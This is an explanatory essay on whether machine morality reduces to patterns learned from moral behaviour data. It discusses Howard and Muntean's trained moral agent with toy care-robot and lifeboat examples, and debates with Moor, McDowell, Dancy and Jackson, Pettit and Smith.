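# Can machine morality be reduced to patterns in moral behaviour data? The objection that moral reasoning and responsibility are lost

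## What is the claim, and what is the objection to it?

Machine ethics is the field, part computer science and part moral philosophy, that studies how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson contrast an ethics for machines with an ethics for the people who use them, which leaves those people responsible for using the machines properly. Most of the ethics of technology is of this second kind. A machine built to make or act on moral distinctions is called an artificial moral agent, whether or not it is a moral agent in the sense that an ordinary adult is.

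A behaviourally trained agent is an artificial moral agent that contains no moral rules and acts on patterns learned from moral behaviour data. These data record what people did, or what verdicts they gave, in morally significant situations. The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean defend such an agent in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), on the premise that builders of moral agents should rely on learning patterns from data rather than on procedures for following rules. Critics reply that such a machine is too simple to be moral, since nothing in it reasons morally or can be held responsible.

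### Rules and examples

The practical motive for machine ethics is that machines already make decisions without a human in control. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, give a mild example. A credit card company's computer blocked Colin Allen's card when he tried to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home, and he had to phone a human agent to unblock it. They then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation. Hundreds of engineers may work on one such system, and they often cannot predict how it will act in a new situation, so ordinary product safety does not cover the problem.

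Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality* (2005), divided the methods in a way that the field still uses. In a top-down design, people state the moral knowledge first, as duties, prohibitions or a quantity to maximise, and programmers translate it into a form that a machine can apply. This approach is attractive because it is predictable, but the translation is difficult. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, observes that a strictly followed rule becomes extremely long because it needs an amendment for every exception, and that rules also conflict with one another. Even a short, sensible rule can go wrong when a machine applies it thoroughly. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and a robot that took this literally might have to search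 the world for people to rescue.

In a bottom-up design, the builders give the machine example cases instead of a moral theory, and a learning procedure extracts whatever regularity connects the cases. Nobody has to state the rules, but Tolmeijer and colleagues also describe the risk that the machine will learn the wrong ones or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Hybrid designs combine written rules with learning, for instance by letting a machine learn within limits that its designers wrote.

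The most common bottom-up method is supervised learning. For example, a care robot may have to decide whether to tell a doctor when a patient refuses medicine. Its builders collect past cases and describe each with three numbers: the hours *h* since the missed dose, the risk *r* of going without it on a scale from 0 to 10, and a mark *e*, which is 1 if the patient has explained the refusal and 0 otherwise. Experienced nurses label each case "tell" or "leave". The builders then choose a family of functions, such as the weighted sum *s* = *ah* + *br* + *ce* + *d*, with the verdict "tell" whenever *s* is above zero. In training, a program searches for the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that bring the verdicts as close as possible to the nurses' labels. It starts from arbitrary values, measures the error over all the cases, shifts each value a little in the direction that lowers the error, and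 repeats.

Suppose it settles on *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5, *c* = −2 and *d* = −2. For a new patient, three hours late, at risk 7, who has explained herself, the sum is 0.3 + 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.2, and the robot leaves her alone. At risk 8 the sum is 0.3, and the robot tells the doctor. The fitted numbers encode something close to a rule that an explained refusal deserves respect unless the danger is great. Nobody wrote that rule, but the nurses' labels followed that pattern. A neural network works on the same principle, but its function is far more flexible and has anything from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable values, few of which are as easy to interpret as *c*.

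Much depends on the kind of data used. One kind records what people do. On the ward, this would be a log of what nurses did after each refusal, including on nights when they were tired. Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, propose training an agent on this kind of data, "describing typical behavior of humans". But the agent is then meant to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, and a log of behaviour alone doesn't include these labels.

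A second kind of data records what people judge. Examples include the nurses' labels and the answers of survey participants who read a described case and say whether the act in it was wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that bottom-up design calls for "correctly labeled" data. Whether a photograph shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, which determines the correct label. As they note, it is controversial whether objective moral values exist that could do the same for moral labels, and even those who believe in such values admit that they are harder to identify than a giraffe.

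People also write about morality, in professional codes, novels, advice columns and arguments with strangers online. Language models learn from such text. Nobody has to label it for the first stage of training, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before, and the right answer is already in the text. This writing describes what people do and how others judge it, and it also includes people's reasons for their judgments, which a ward log or a column of labels does not.

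### What "moral machine" can mean

People who disagree about whether a machine can be moral are often talking about different things. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four senses in which a machine can be ethical.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that Qatar introduced for camel racing also qualify, because they reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground and a cash machine that checks the account before it pays out. Moor describes this as built-in virtue, and he also allows for built-in vice, as in a computer that a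 virus has configured to send spam.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's test is that they act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. A cash machine acts only according to ethics, because it gives out the right money but honesty plays no part in how it works. Full ethical agents can do everything explicit agents can, and they also have features that people usually ascribe to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality, which is the capacity of a mental state to be about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor advises machine ethics researchers to aim for explicit agents and to leave open the possibility of full ones.

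A behaviourally trained agent has no obvious place in Moor's typology. Moor allows that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network, which suggests that such an agent is explicit. But in his summary, explicit agents have general principles or rules that they adjust to the situation, and the care robot has only its four numbers. An earlier version of the typology, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor 2007), also counts as explicit an agent that merely acts as if it had such principles, and adds that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues are stricter, requiring that an explicit agent's normative premises be found directly in its programming or reasoning process. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń 2025) classes most current applications, from autonomous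 vehicles to content filters, as implicit agents, on the ground that their designers hard-coded the moral behaviour as safety constraints. That reason does not apply to an agent whose designers hard-coded nothing moral.

### Two readings of the claim

The thesis that machine morality reduces to patterns in data can mean two things. Practical reduction is the claim that learning the patterns is enough to build a machine that behaves well. Constitutive reduction is the stronger claim that for a machine to be moral is nothing more than for it to have those patterns.

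Much of machine ethics needs only the practical claim. Allen, Wallach and Smit describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act "as if" they were moral agents, and they put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They disagree about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agree that the work can go ahead either way. They remark that a machine that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does little to protect the people it harms.

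They also discuss a test that suits this aim. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would allow. Allen and colleagues concede that matching humans may be too low a standard. But passing even a stricter test would show only that the machine behaves well.

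The care robot shows how the practical claim can hold without the constitutive one. Suppose that for ten years, whenever a patient refuses, it does what the best nurse on the ward would have done. Practical reduction is then true for that ward. Suppose also that the nurse is a moral agent partly because she acts on her understanding that the patient's life matters and that the patient has the right to refuse. If a weighted sum does not amount to such an understanding, the robot behaves as well as the nurse but lacks something that makes her moral. A defender of the constitutive claim must argue either that this understanding is itself a pattern of the right kind or that being moral does not require it.

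### The simplicity objection

Against the constitutive claim in particular, critics can argue as follows.

1. Everything in a behaviourally trained agent that bears on its moral conduct is a pattern fitted to moral behaviour data.
2. To reason morally is to settle what to do in the light of the considerations for and against it, and carrying a fitted pattern over to a new case is not doing that.
3. Therefore a behaviourally trained agent does no moral reasoning. (First conclusion, from 1 and 2.)
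4. An agent can bear responsibility for an act only if it can reason morally and only if praise and blame can mean something to it.
5. Praise and blame can mean nothing to a fitted pattern; people can only adjust it.
6. Therefore a behaviourally trained agent cannot bear responsibility for what it does. (Second conclusion, from 3 and 4, or from 1, 4 and 5.)

A system is "simple" here if it contains only fitted values, however many there are. A network with a trillion adjustable values would therefore be as simple as the robot with four.

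One argument for the first conclusion is Aristotelian. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that AI is not capable of it. Full virtue in Aristotle's sense requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and they hold that its exercise is based on neither rules nor generalizations. If they are right, a bottom-up machine trained on examples is no more capable of full virtue than a top-down machine given rules, because a function fitted to examples is a generalization from them.

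Both halves of the objection are related to arguments about consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) review the debate in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and find two main arguments that a moral agent must be conscious. One is that competent moral decisions depend on empathy, moral emotion and a conscious grasp of values. The other is that praise and blame lose their point if the recipient cannot feel pride, shame or remorse. The simplicity objection can draw on both but does not strictly need either, since a critic might hold that a conscious machine that only extrapolated from past cases would still not be reasoning.

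It is also possible to accept one of the two conclusions without the other. Some philosophers in Behdadi and Munthe's review hold that consciousness is necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency, and Moor is content with machines that are responsible only in the causal sense, which people repair or reprogram when they go wrong. The two conclusions are also separable in the numbered argument. Someone who showed that a trained agent does reason morally would have removed one reason for the second conclusion, but would still have to answer the point that blame means nothing to the agent.

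Defenders of the trained agent can accept the first premise and still reply in two ways. They can say that morality is emergent, meaning that the trained system as a whole has it although no part does. Or they can say that morality is statistical, meaning that it is a regularity in the agent's conduct over many cases and need not appear in any single step of its computation. If either reply is right, morality is not a basic part of the system, so a critic who finds no moral component among the fitted values has not yet shown that the agent lacks morality.

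## How does a machine built from moral patterns work?

Howard and Muntean changed the design of their proposed agent over three papers. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2014), they proposed an agent built on genetic algorithms, which are search procedures modelled on natural selection. Rules could supply the starting population for the search or correct its results, but they did not form the program's main structure. Muntean and Howard described this first model as "only prospective at this stage". In their 2016 paper, they kept ethical assumptions to a minimum and turned to neural networks that evolve. In their 2017 chapter, they combined neural networks with evolutionary search and applied this to decisions about a lifeboat. They offer readers the program and data on request.

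### From a described case to a verdict

The agent's task is classification. It receives a description of a case and returns one of three verdicts: right, wrong or neutral. The description covers the facts of the situation, an action that someone could take, the physical consequences of that action, and the intention behind it. In symbols, the agent computes a function

*V* = *f*(*F*, *A*, *C*, *I*),

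where *F* stands for the facts, *A* for the action, *C* for the consequences, *I* for the intention and *V* for the verdict. Each of the four inputs is a list of numbers.

The lifeboat comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1974 compared rich countries to boats with limited room and the world's poor to swimmers who want to come aboard. An example with an actual boat, which has four places, three people aboard and two in the water, shows how the function works. The cases and labels in this table are an illustration, not Howard and Muntean's data.

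| Case | Action | Physical consequence | Intention | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take one swimmer aboard | Four live, one drowns | To save a life | Right |
| B | Take one swimmer aboard | Four live, one drowns | To collect a bribe from that swimmer | Wrong |
| C | Take both swimmers aboard | The boat sinks and all five drown | To save two lives | Wrong |
| D | Take neither aboard | Three live, two drown | To keep the boat steady | Wrong |
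| E | Ask two passengers to swap seats | Nobody's chances change | To let one of them stretch a leg | Neutral |

Cases A and B differ only in intention, and the label changes from right to wrong. Howard and Muntean use intention data for this kind of case. In their lifeboat example, the data record whether someone wants a bribe or has a personal interest in saving a specific passenger.

Not everyone would accept the label on case B. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that saving a person from drowning is right even if the rescuer does it in the hope of being paid. If Mill had labelled the cases, a network trained on them would have learned to ignore the intention. The same network design can produce either result, depending on the labels.

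To put the cases into a network, someone has to turn them into numbers. Case A might become (4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 0): four places, three people aboard, two in the water, one taken in, four survivors, and a mark *g* that is 0 because nobody is acting for private gain. Case B would be (4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 1). Any function that ignores the last number must give A and B the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

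With these inputs, a simple sum can classify the first four cases. Let *c* be the number of survivors, and let the verdict be "right" whenever *s* = *c* − 2*g* − 3.5 is above zero. Case A scores 0.5 and the other three score below zero. But the sum is this simple only because somebody else has already worked out that five people would sink the boat, and the description includes the resulting number of survivors.

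The problem is harder without the number of survivors. Among the well-meant actions, A, C and D, taking in nobody is wrong, taking in one swimmer is right, and taking in two is wrong. A weighted sum can only steadily rise or fall as the number taken in goes up, so no choice of weights gives the right answer for all three. A single-layer network, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs, therefore fails.

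A multi-layer network has hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, and two are enough here. The first, *h*₁, switches from 0 to 1 when at least one swimmer comes aboard. The second, *h*₂, switches from 0 to 1 when the people aboard plus those taken in exceed the number of places. The sum *s* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − *g* − 0.5 then gives 0.5 for case A, −0.5 for B, −1.5 for C and −0.5 for D, so all four verdicts are correct. The second hidden unit detects overloaded boats. It is defined by hand here for clarity, but training can produce such a unit without anyone specifying it, because a unit that responds to overloading reduces the error. A full version would have an output for each of the three verdicts and return the one with the highest score.

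### Training and selection

Howard and Muntean restrict their model to supervised learning, though they consider deep learning and reinforcement learning equally promising. As with the care robot, training makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error. This requires hidden units whose output changes smoothly with their input. If the output switched abruptly, a small change in a weight would usually have no effect on the error, and the program could not calculate which way to adjust the weight.

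This procedure can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that any small change makes worse, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. It also can't change the network's layout, which someone has already chosen, and a network with too few hidden units may never fit the cases.

Evolutionary search can help with both. The program creates a population of networks with different weights or layouts and gives each a fitness score, such as the share of cases that it labels correctly. It discards the low scorers and makes new networks from the rest by combining parts of two networks or changing one at random. Then it scores the new population and repeats, often for hundreds of generations. Because the search tests many networks and sometimes makes large changes, it is less likely to stay in a poor local minimum.

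The fitness score can reward more than accuracy. Howard and Muntean mention that a designer can add conditions for simplicity, speed and the number of hidden layers. Suppose one network labels 95% of the cases correctly with 40 hidden units, and another labels 93% correctly with 5. If the score subtracts a tenth of a point for each hidden unit, the first network scores 91 and the second 92.5, so the smaller network survives even though it makes more mistakes.

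Howard and Muntean also consider the reverse arrangement, where a neural network supplies the starting population for an evolutionary search, and an arrangement where both methods work on the problem at the same time. They briefly assess an extension to NEAT, a method by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen that evolves a network's layout and weights together. NEAT starts from very small networks and adds units and connections by random mutation. It also groups similar networks so that they compete mainly with one another, which gives a new layout time to improve before it has to beat established ones.

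The surviving network must also handle cases it has not met. Muntean and Howard write that their agent is "supposedly" able to predict behaviour consistent with the training set, and the lifeboat example shows why they need the hedge. If a boat has two places, with one person aboard and one in the water, taking the swimmer in saves everybody. The network with two hidden units scores this act 0.5 and classifies it as right. The simpler formula, which counts survivors, gives 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and classifies it as wrong. Both formulas fit cases A to D perfectly, so those cases give no reason to choose one over the other, and a preference for simplicity would pick the wrong one.

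### When the networks disagree with a label

The best networks in a population may all misclassify the same case. Their designers might then conclude that the machine has revealed a mistake in its teachers' moral judgment, and change the case's label.

When a network's output differs from a case's label, the output may be correct. Suppose someone mistakenly labels a sixth lifeboat case "wrong", although it resembles case A in every way that matters. A network that fits the other cases well will tend to classify it as right. If the outputs of many networks with different layouts all differ from the label, there is good reason to re-examine the case.

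But the same thing happens when the label is correct and the description is incomplete. Suppose the person in charge had promised the last place to one swimmer but gave it to the other. Someone who knew about the promise might well label the act wrong. The six numbers can't record a promise, so this case has the same description as A, and no network can label both correctly. Changing the label would delete the only trace of the promise from the data. It would also raise every network's accuracy without any of them having learned anything.

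Agreement among the networks does not show whether the label or the description was at fault, because they all learned from the same inputs and labels and so lack the same information. Selection for simplicity can add to the problem by favouring a network that ignores an unusual case over one that grows extra units to accommodate it. A person has to go back to the case and judge it.

Checking labels in this way gives practical reduction modest support, because a network that flags inconsistent verdicts is useful to the people who gave them. Wrong labels are more of a problem for constitutive reduction, because if being moral consisted only in having the patterns in the data, it is hard to see what standard the data could fail to meet. A defender can answer that the standard is the wider pattern in people's moral judgments as a whole, and that any one set of labels is an imperfect sample of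 it. Howard and Muntean discuss an idea of this kind from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who distinguishes naive folk morality from a mature version that remains after people have removed its inconsistent and counterintuitive parts. On that view, correcting a wrong label is a small part of this revision, but people still have to do it.

*Moral coherentism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Muntean 2024) builds on the idea that judgments can correct one another. Moral coherentism holds that a moral judgment is justified by its fit with other judgments, rather than by resting on a foundation that needs no support. Muntean assumes that the data divide into a factual part and a moral part, both with complex patterns that a machine can learn. He then looks for agreement across a population of artificial agents. This might catch errors peculiar to one agent, but it would miss an error in the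 labels that all the agents learned from, because they would agree on it.

### Why such a machine might count as moral

So far the agent is a classifier, much like one that sorts X-rays. Howard and Muntean need philosophical premises to describe it as a moral agent.

Howard and Muntean call their general position moral dispositional functionalism. Functionalism began as a theory of the mind. It defines pain, for example, as whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing and avoidance, whether in a brain or in something else. Moral functionalism, applied to agents, holds that something is a moral agent because of what its states do, not what it is made of. This doesn't rule out computers or groups of people in advance, and Howard and Muntean allow that companies and a military chain of command might be moral agents.

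The name "moral functionalism" comes from Jackson and Philip Pettit, who used it for a different subject, moral properties. On their account, a word such as "fair" gets its meaning from its place in a network of everyday moral beliefs, and fairness is whatever property fills that place. They also hold that two acts exactly alike in every descriptive respect, including their effects and people's attitudes, are morally alike.

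This last claim, which philosophers call supervenience, gives the trained agent some support. It implies that two acts with the same complete description deserve the same verdict, so there is a function from descriptions to verdicts for a machine to learn. But the function takes complete descriptions, and a network gets six numbers, or at best a few thousand. The promise in the lifeboat was a descriptive difference that the numbers left out. Supervenience also doesn't imply that the function is simple enough for anyone to learn from examples.

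Even a machine that had learned the whole function might not be a moral agent in the functionalist's sense. In everyday morality, agents issue verdicts, but they also notice reasons, act on them, feel guilt and answer for what they did. A functionalist could accept that a machine that did all this would be a moral agent, but deny that a classifier does it. Peter Danielson, another philosopher whose functionalism Howard and Muntean discuss, gives moral agents a more demanding role than classification and requires them to be rational. His artificial agents cooperate only with others who will cooperate in turn, and he argues that keeping a promise can be rational for such an agent.

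Howard and Muntean also accept that functionalism is compatible with all the main ethical theories. A machine that strictly applied written rules could satisfy functionalism too. They prefer training because of a further premise about virtue.

Virtue ethics focuses on a person's character rather than on single acts. A virtue such as courage is a settled disposition that people acquire through practice. Training also gives a network stable dispositions, because it changes the weights that determine how the network responds to new cases. Howard and Muntean therefore regard the agent's education as a kind of moral development. They draw on Julia Annas, who compares virtues to practical skills.

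Howard and Muntean quote a passage in which Annas compares the practical *reasoning* involved in a virtue with the reasoning of someone who exercises a skill. If she is right, a disposition to give good verdicts is not enough for virtue, because reasoning is part of virtue. This is a difficulty for the comparison, and it bears directly on the simplicity objection. Howard and Muntean call the analogy between human moral development and machine learning "convoluted" and leave a detailed analysis of it for another occasion.

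Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, adopts their functionalism and openly acknowledges what it leaves out. A person who tries to be fair needs a rich understanding of fairness and has to connect it with her own experience and motives. Stenseke argues that artificial virtue is feasible only if its builders give up trying to capture the full depth of a theory made for human beings. A machine's virtues would instead depend on its job, so a companion robot for the elderly and a self-driving car would need different ones. Stenseke also found that none of the few published articles on building virtuous machines gave details of an implementation, and wrote the paper partly for that reason.

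Howard and Muntean also put cases before principles. Their agent is meant to illustrate particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, and they find partial support for this view in the networks that Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing. Starting from cases is a reasonable method even for someone who believes in principles, since children also meet particular cases before they can state a principle. It is less clear that the method gives evidence against principles, because the hidden unit that detects overloaded boats functions much like one.

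### Patterns without meanings

The lifeboat network does not use the word "bribe" in its computation. If someone renamed the "bribe" column "Q7", training would produce the same weights and verdicts. Muntean (2017), in *Pattern computationalism (pattern-alism) in machine ethics*, develops this observation into a position he calls moral pattern computationalism.

Philosophers disagree about what computation is. On a semantic view, a physical system computes only if its states represent something, as a calculator's states represent numbers. On a structural view, a system computes if its causes and effects are organised in the same way as the steps of the computation, regardless of what, if anything, its states represent. Muntean's position resembles the structural view in some respects, since it plays down the role of meaning in a moral machine's computation and stresses the patterns in moral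 behaviour data. If he is right, the objection that the machine does not understand the word "bribe" is irrelevant, because its computation does not depend on the word.

A critic can reply that the same network has a second use. Suppose a van has four slots, with three parcels inside and two on the pavement. A dispatcher accepts a load if at least one parcel goes in, the van is not overfull and no parcel has a red sticker. If stickers replace bribes, the numbers and verdicts match those in cases A to D, so the network that judges lifeboats would also judge van loads with no change to its weights. If its internal pattern makes it a moral agent, then it is also a moral agent when it judges van loads.

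Muntean could answer that he is concerned with patterns in *moral* data, and the dispatcher's records are not moral data. But then the network's moral character depends on where its data came from or what people use it for, which are both outside the network. A defender who wants to locate the moral character inside the network can say that the coincidence is possible only because the example is tiny. Real moral life involves promises, family ties, consent, desert and much else, and perhaps nothing else in the world has the same structure. This is a better answer, but it makes the constitutive claim depend on the richness of the pattern, so a small network trained on lifeboat cases would not qualify.

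### What the agent leaves out

Howard and Muntean claim less than the phrase "moral agent" suggests. They aim to replicate moral behaviour more than moral reasoning, and they say that moral judgment, moral reasoning and above all moral justification are harder for any model of this kind to capture. They still require the agent to justify its actions by reconstructing its decisions, but allow that the justification may be a rationalisation after the fact.

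In the lifeboat example, a second program could reconstruct a reason after the network has classified case B as wrong. It changes one input at a time and runs the network again. When it sets the bribery mark to 0, the verdict changes to right, so it outputs the explanation that the act was wrong because of the bribe. This explanation is accurate in that the mark did make the difference, but the network reached its verdict without using any such explanation and would have reached the same verdict if nobody had asked for a reason.

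Intentions have an equally limited role. The intentions in the model belong to the human whose act the agent is judging. Howard and Muntean say that these intentions correspond to no internal function of the agent and are "just data, with no special status". The network can therefore mark a bribe as wrong without having any motives of its own.

This creates a practical problem, because Howard and Muntean place their agent among the behaviour readers, which respond to what others do without attributing thoughts to them. The behaviour in cases A and B is identical, so video of the two rescues would look the same. Only someone who knew or guessed the motive could fill in the table's intention column, and a person has done this in advance. A machine at sea would have to infer the motive from further evidence, such as money changing hands, or do without it.

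A classifier can also guide the machine's own conduct if it rates each available option and the machine carries out one rated right. To rate those options, the classifier needs a value for the machine's intention. The designers could fix that value at "no private gain", but then the intention column could not distinguish between the machine's options. Or they could give the machine goals and supply them to the classifier, but then the machine would need a part that the model does not describe.

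*'Distributed virtues' of social robots* (2025), a more recent, unpublished paper in Muntean's list of works, keeps moral functionalism but attributes some virtues to a network of people and robots together rather than to each robot alone. It treats learning moral and factual patterns as the minimum for moral cognition, and also requires every member of the network, human or artificial, to know the limits of its own moral reasoning. The lifeboat classifier lacks this knowledge and returns a verdict for any numbers it receives, even those for a boat with minus two places.

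## Is there a pattern in moral cases to be learned?

The lifeboat network could learn its cases because they had something in common that its hidden units could detect. Training moral agents on data would require moral cases in general to have something detectable in common too, and some philosophers deny that they do. In their view, the acts that people rightly call cruel may have nothing in common except that they are cruel.

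### The outsider

John McDowell gave the best-known argument for this view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Imagine an outsider who wants to learn how a community uses a moral word such as "cruel" without sharing its members' moral concerns. She records each act they call cruel, describes it in non-moral terms, and looks for what the acts share. McDowell argued that she may never find it, however long her list grows, because there may be no non-moral way of grouping just those acts together. She would then be unable to work out which new acts the members would call cruel. To see why the acts belong together, she might have to understand the word as the members do.

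Shapelessness is the idea that the acts that fall under a moral concept share no pattern that anyone can state in non-moral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes several examples that philosophers use to motivate it. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as possible cruelties, and contrasts them with the pain of a spinal tap. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing might be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations can continue indefinitely.

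A behaviourally trained agent is much like the outsider, since it receives descriptions of acts and people's verdicts on them. If the descriptions of cruel acts share no pattern, the agent could fit every case in its training data and still misjudge the next one.

Väyrynen distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. On the weak version, no non-moral pattern is part of the *meaning* of "cruel", so understanding the word does not reveal one. On the strong version, no such pattern exists, so even a full investigation of which acts are cruel would not find one. Only the strong version is a problem for the machine, because a pattern can be discovered even if it is not part of a word's meaning, as chemists discovered the chemical formula of water.

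Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature for the strong version of shapelessness. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness, and the firmest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is that the strong version may be true for all we know. Complexity would not establish it, because a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words is still a pattern. This matters for neural networks because they routinely fit functions that nobody can state.

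Väyrynen also argues that the difficulty extends beyond morality. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in other terms, and "painful" seems no easier. Nobody can define a horse in terms of pixel colours, yet image classifiers learn to recognise horses from them. The lack of a definition is therefore poor evidence that a machine cannot learn a concept. McDowell's defenders can answer that horses share an anatomy while cruel acts share no comparable feature, but that answer assumes the strong version.

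The wording of the cases also matters. If a description contains words such as "bribe", "innocent" or "betrayed", someone with moral understanding has already partly classified the case. A language model learns from people's own accounts of what they did, which contain many such words. McDowell's argument applies fully only to a learner whose inputs contain no such words.

### Reasons that change sides

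Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, bases the case against moral principles on holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. The humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will appreciate it, and a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all.

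Dancy's position is more radical than that of W. D. Ross, who thought in 1930 that some features always count the same way. On his view, for example, the fact that an act would show gratitude always counts in its favour, even when something else outweighs it. Philosophers call such a claim a contributory principle, because it states what one feature contributes to the verdict without settling the verdict. Dancy doubts even these principles. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism may allow that there are some principles, while denying that the rationality of moral thought depends on them.

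Holism alone is no obstacle to a machine. Let *f* be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 otherwise, let *g* be 1 if the listener is grieving and 0 otherwise, and let the score be *s* = *f* − 2*fg*. Humour then adds a point when the listener is not grieving and subtracts one when the listener is. The effect of humour reverses with context, but the formula is short, and a multi-layer network could learn it from a few examples. Generalists, who defend principles, make the same point against Dancy when they argue that reasons can depend on context in ways that a finite principle describes. Kant, for example, on one reading, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits the act.

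The machine would have difficulty learning from moral cases if no finite formula described how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that particularists are also committed to the claim that no such formula exists, and that this damages their own position. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, and Berker holds that this phrase is hard to make sense of if no formula could express how reasons combine.

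### The argument from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), begin with how new facts change people's moral verdicts. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that it saved a life and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again.

Their main argument against shapelessness, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs and criticises, has four steps.

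1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases that they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the old and new cases have something in common, which people have picked up even if they cannot state it.
4. Therefore the acts to which the word applies are not shapeless.

The common element may be a disjunction, a list of alternatives. Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose the first and second of four games share feature *F*₁, the second and third share *F*₂, and the third and fourth share *F*₃. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count that as a pattern.

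They add an argument from supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Moral words apply to acts because of their non-moral features, so someone who opposes contraception as unnatural has to explain why she does not oppose spectacles. If wrong acts had nothing in common at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" so consistently.

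Supervenience alone does not guarantee a pattern that can be learned. It guarantees some function from complete descriptions to verdicts, but that function may have no order in it. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features completely describe every case, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and that a coin toss settles whether each one is "right" or "wrong". The result satisfies supervenience, because cases with the same description have the same verdict, but someone who had seen 1,023 of the verdicts would have only an even chance of guessing the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the debate generally agree that such a function is not a moral principle. It is one huge disjunction, full of irrelevant detail, and it does not explain why any case is right or wrong.

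The case for a pattern therefore has to rest on the argument from finite learning. It is the better argument, because nobody could learn the coin-toss table except by memorising it, and people can judge new moral cases.

### The particularists' answers

Tsu collects four replies. The first, suggested by Jay Garfield's work, is that human minds are limited, so people could learn a common element only if it were short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game".

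Two more replies offer a different explanation of how people judge new cases. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical examples. Her subjects took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which is hard to explain if they were checking for a feature that all birds share. John Horty appeals to defaults, which are generalisations with exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. If moral competence consists of prototypes or defaults, people can judge new cases even though no single feature unites the cases.

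These two replies may succeed against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but they do not count against the machine. A program can store typical cases for each verdict and give a new case the verdict of the stored case it most resembles. Harman and Kulkarni (2009) point out in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* that a nearest-neighbour classifier still defines a rule from features to classifications. Tsu's example of things that differ in nature but share a name is jade, which comprises two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemistry. Tsu dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial commonality. But a machine that had learned it would still identify jade correctly every time, which is all that practical reduction requires.

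The last reply comes from McDowell. On this view, people's responses unite the acts that fall under a moral concept, and only someone who shares those people's form of life can see the unity. Tsu describes a grown man who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety in this, but a foreigner may watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why they are pious.

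This reply makes the task harder, because the machine would have to learn about the people who respond as well as about the acts. But people's responses are also part of the natural world. Something finite in each person produces them, and moral behaviour data record them. The pattern may be as complicated as the people are, in which case six numbers are unlikely to capture it, but that is no reason to think there is no pattern. The larger worry is that the machine would learn how a community *uses* the word "pious". A community can be wrong about which acts are pious, so the gap between is and ought remains.

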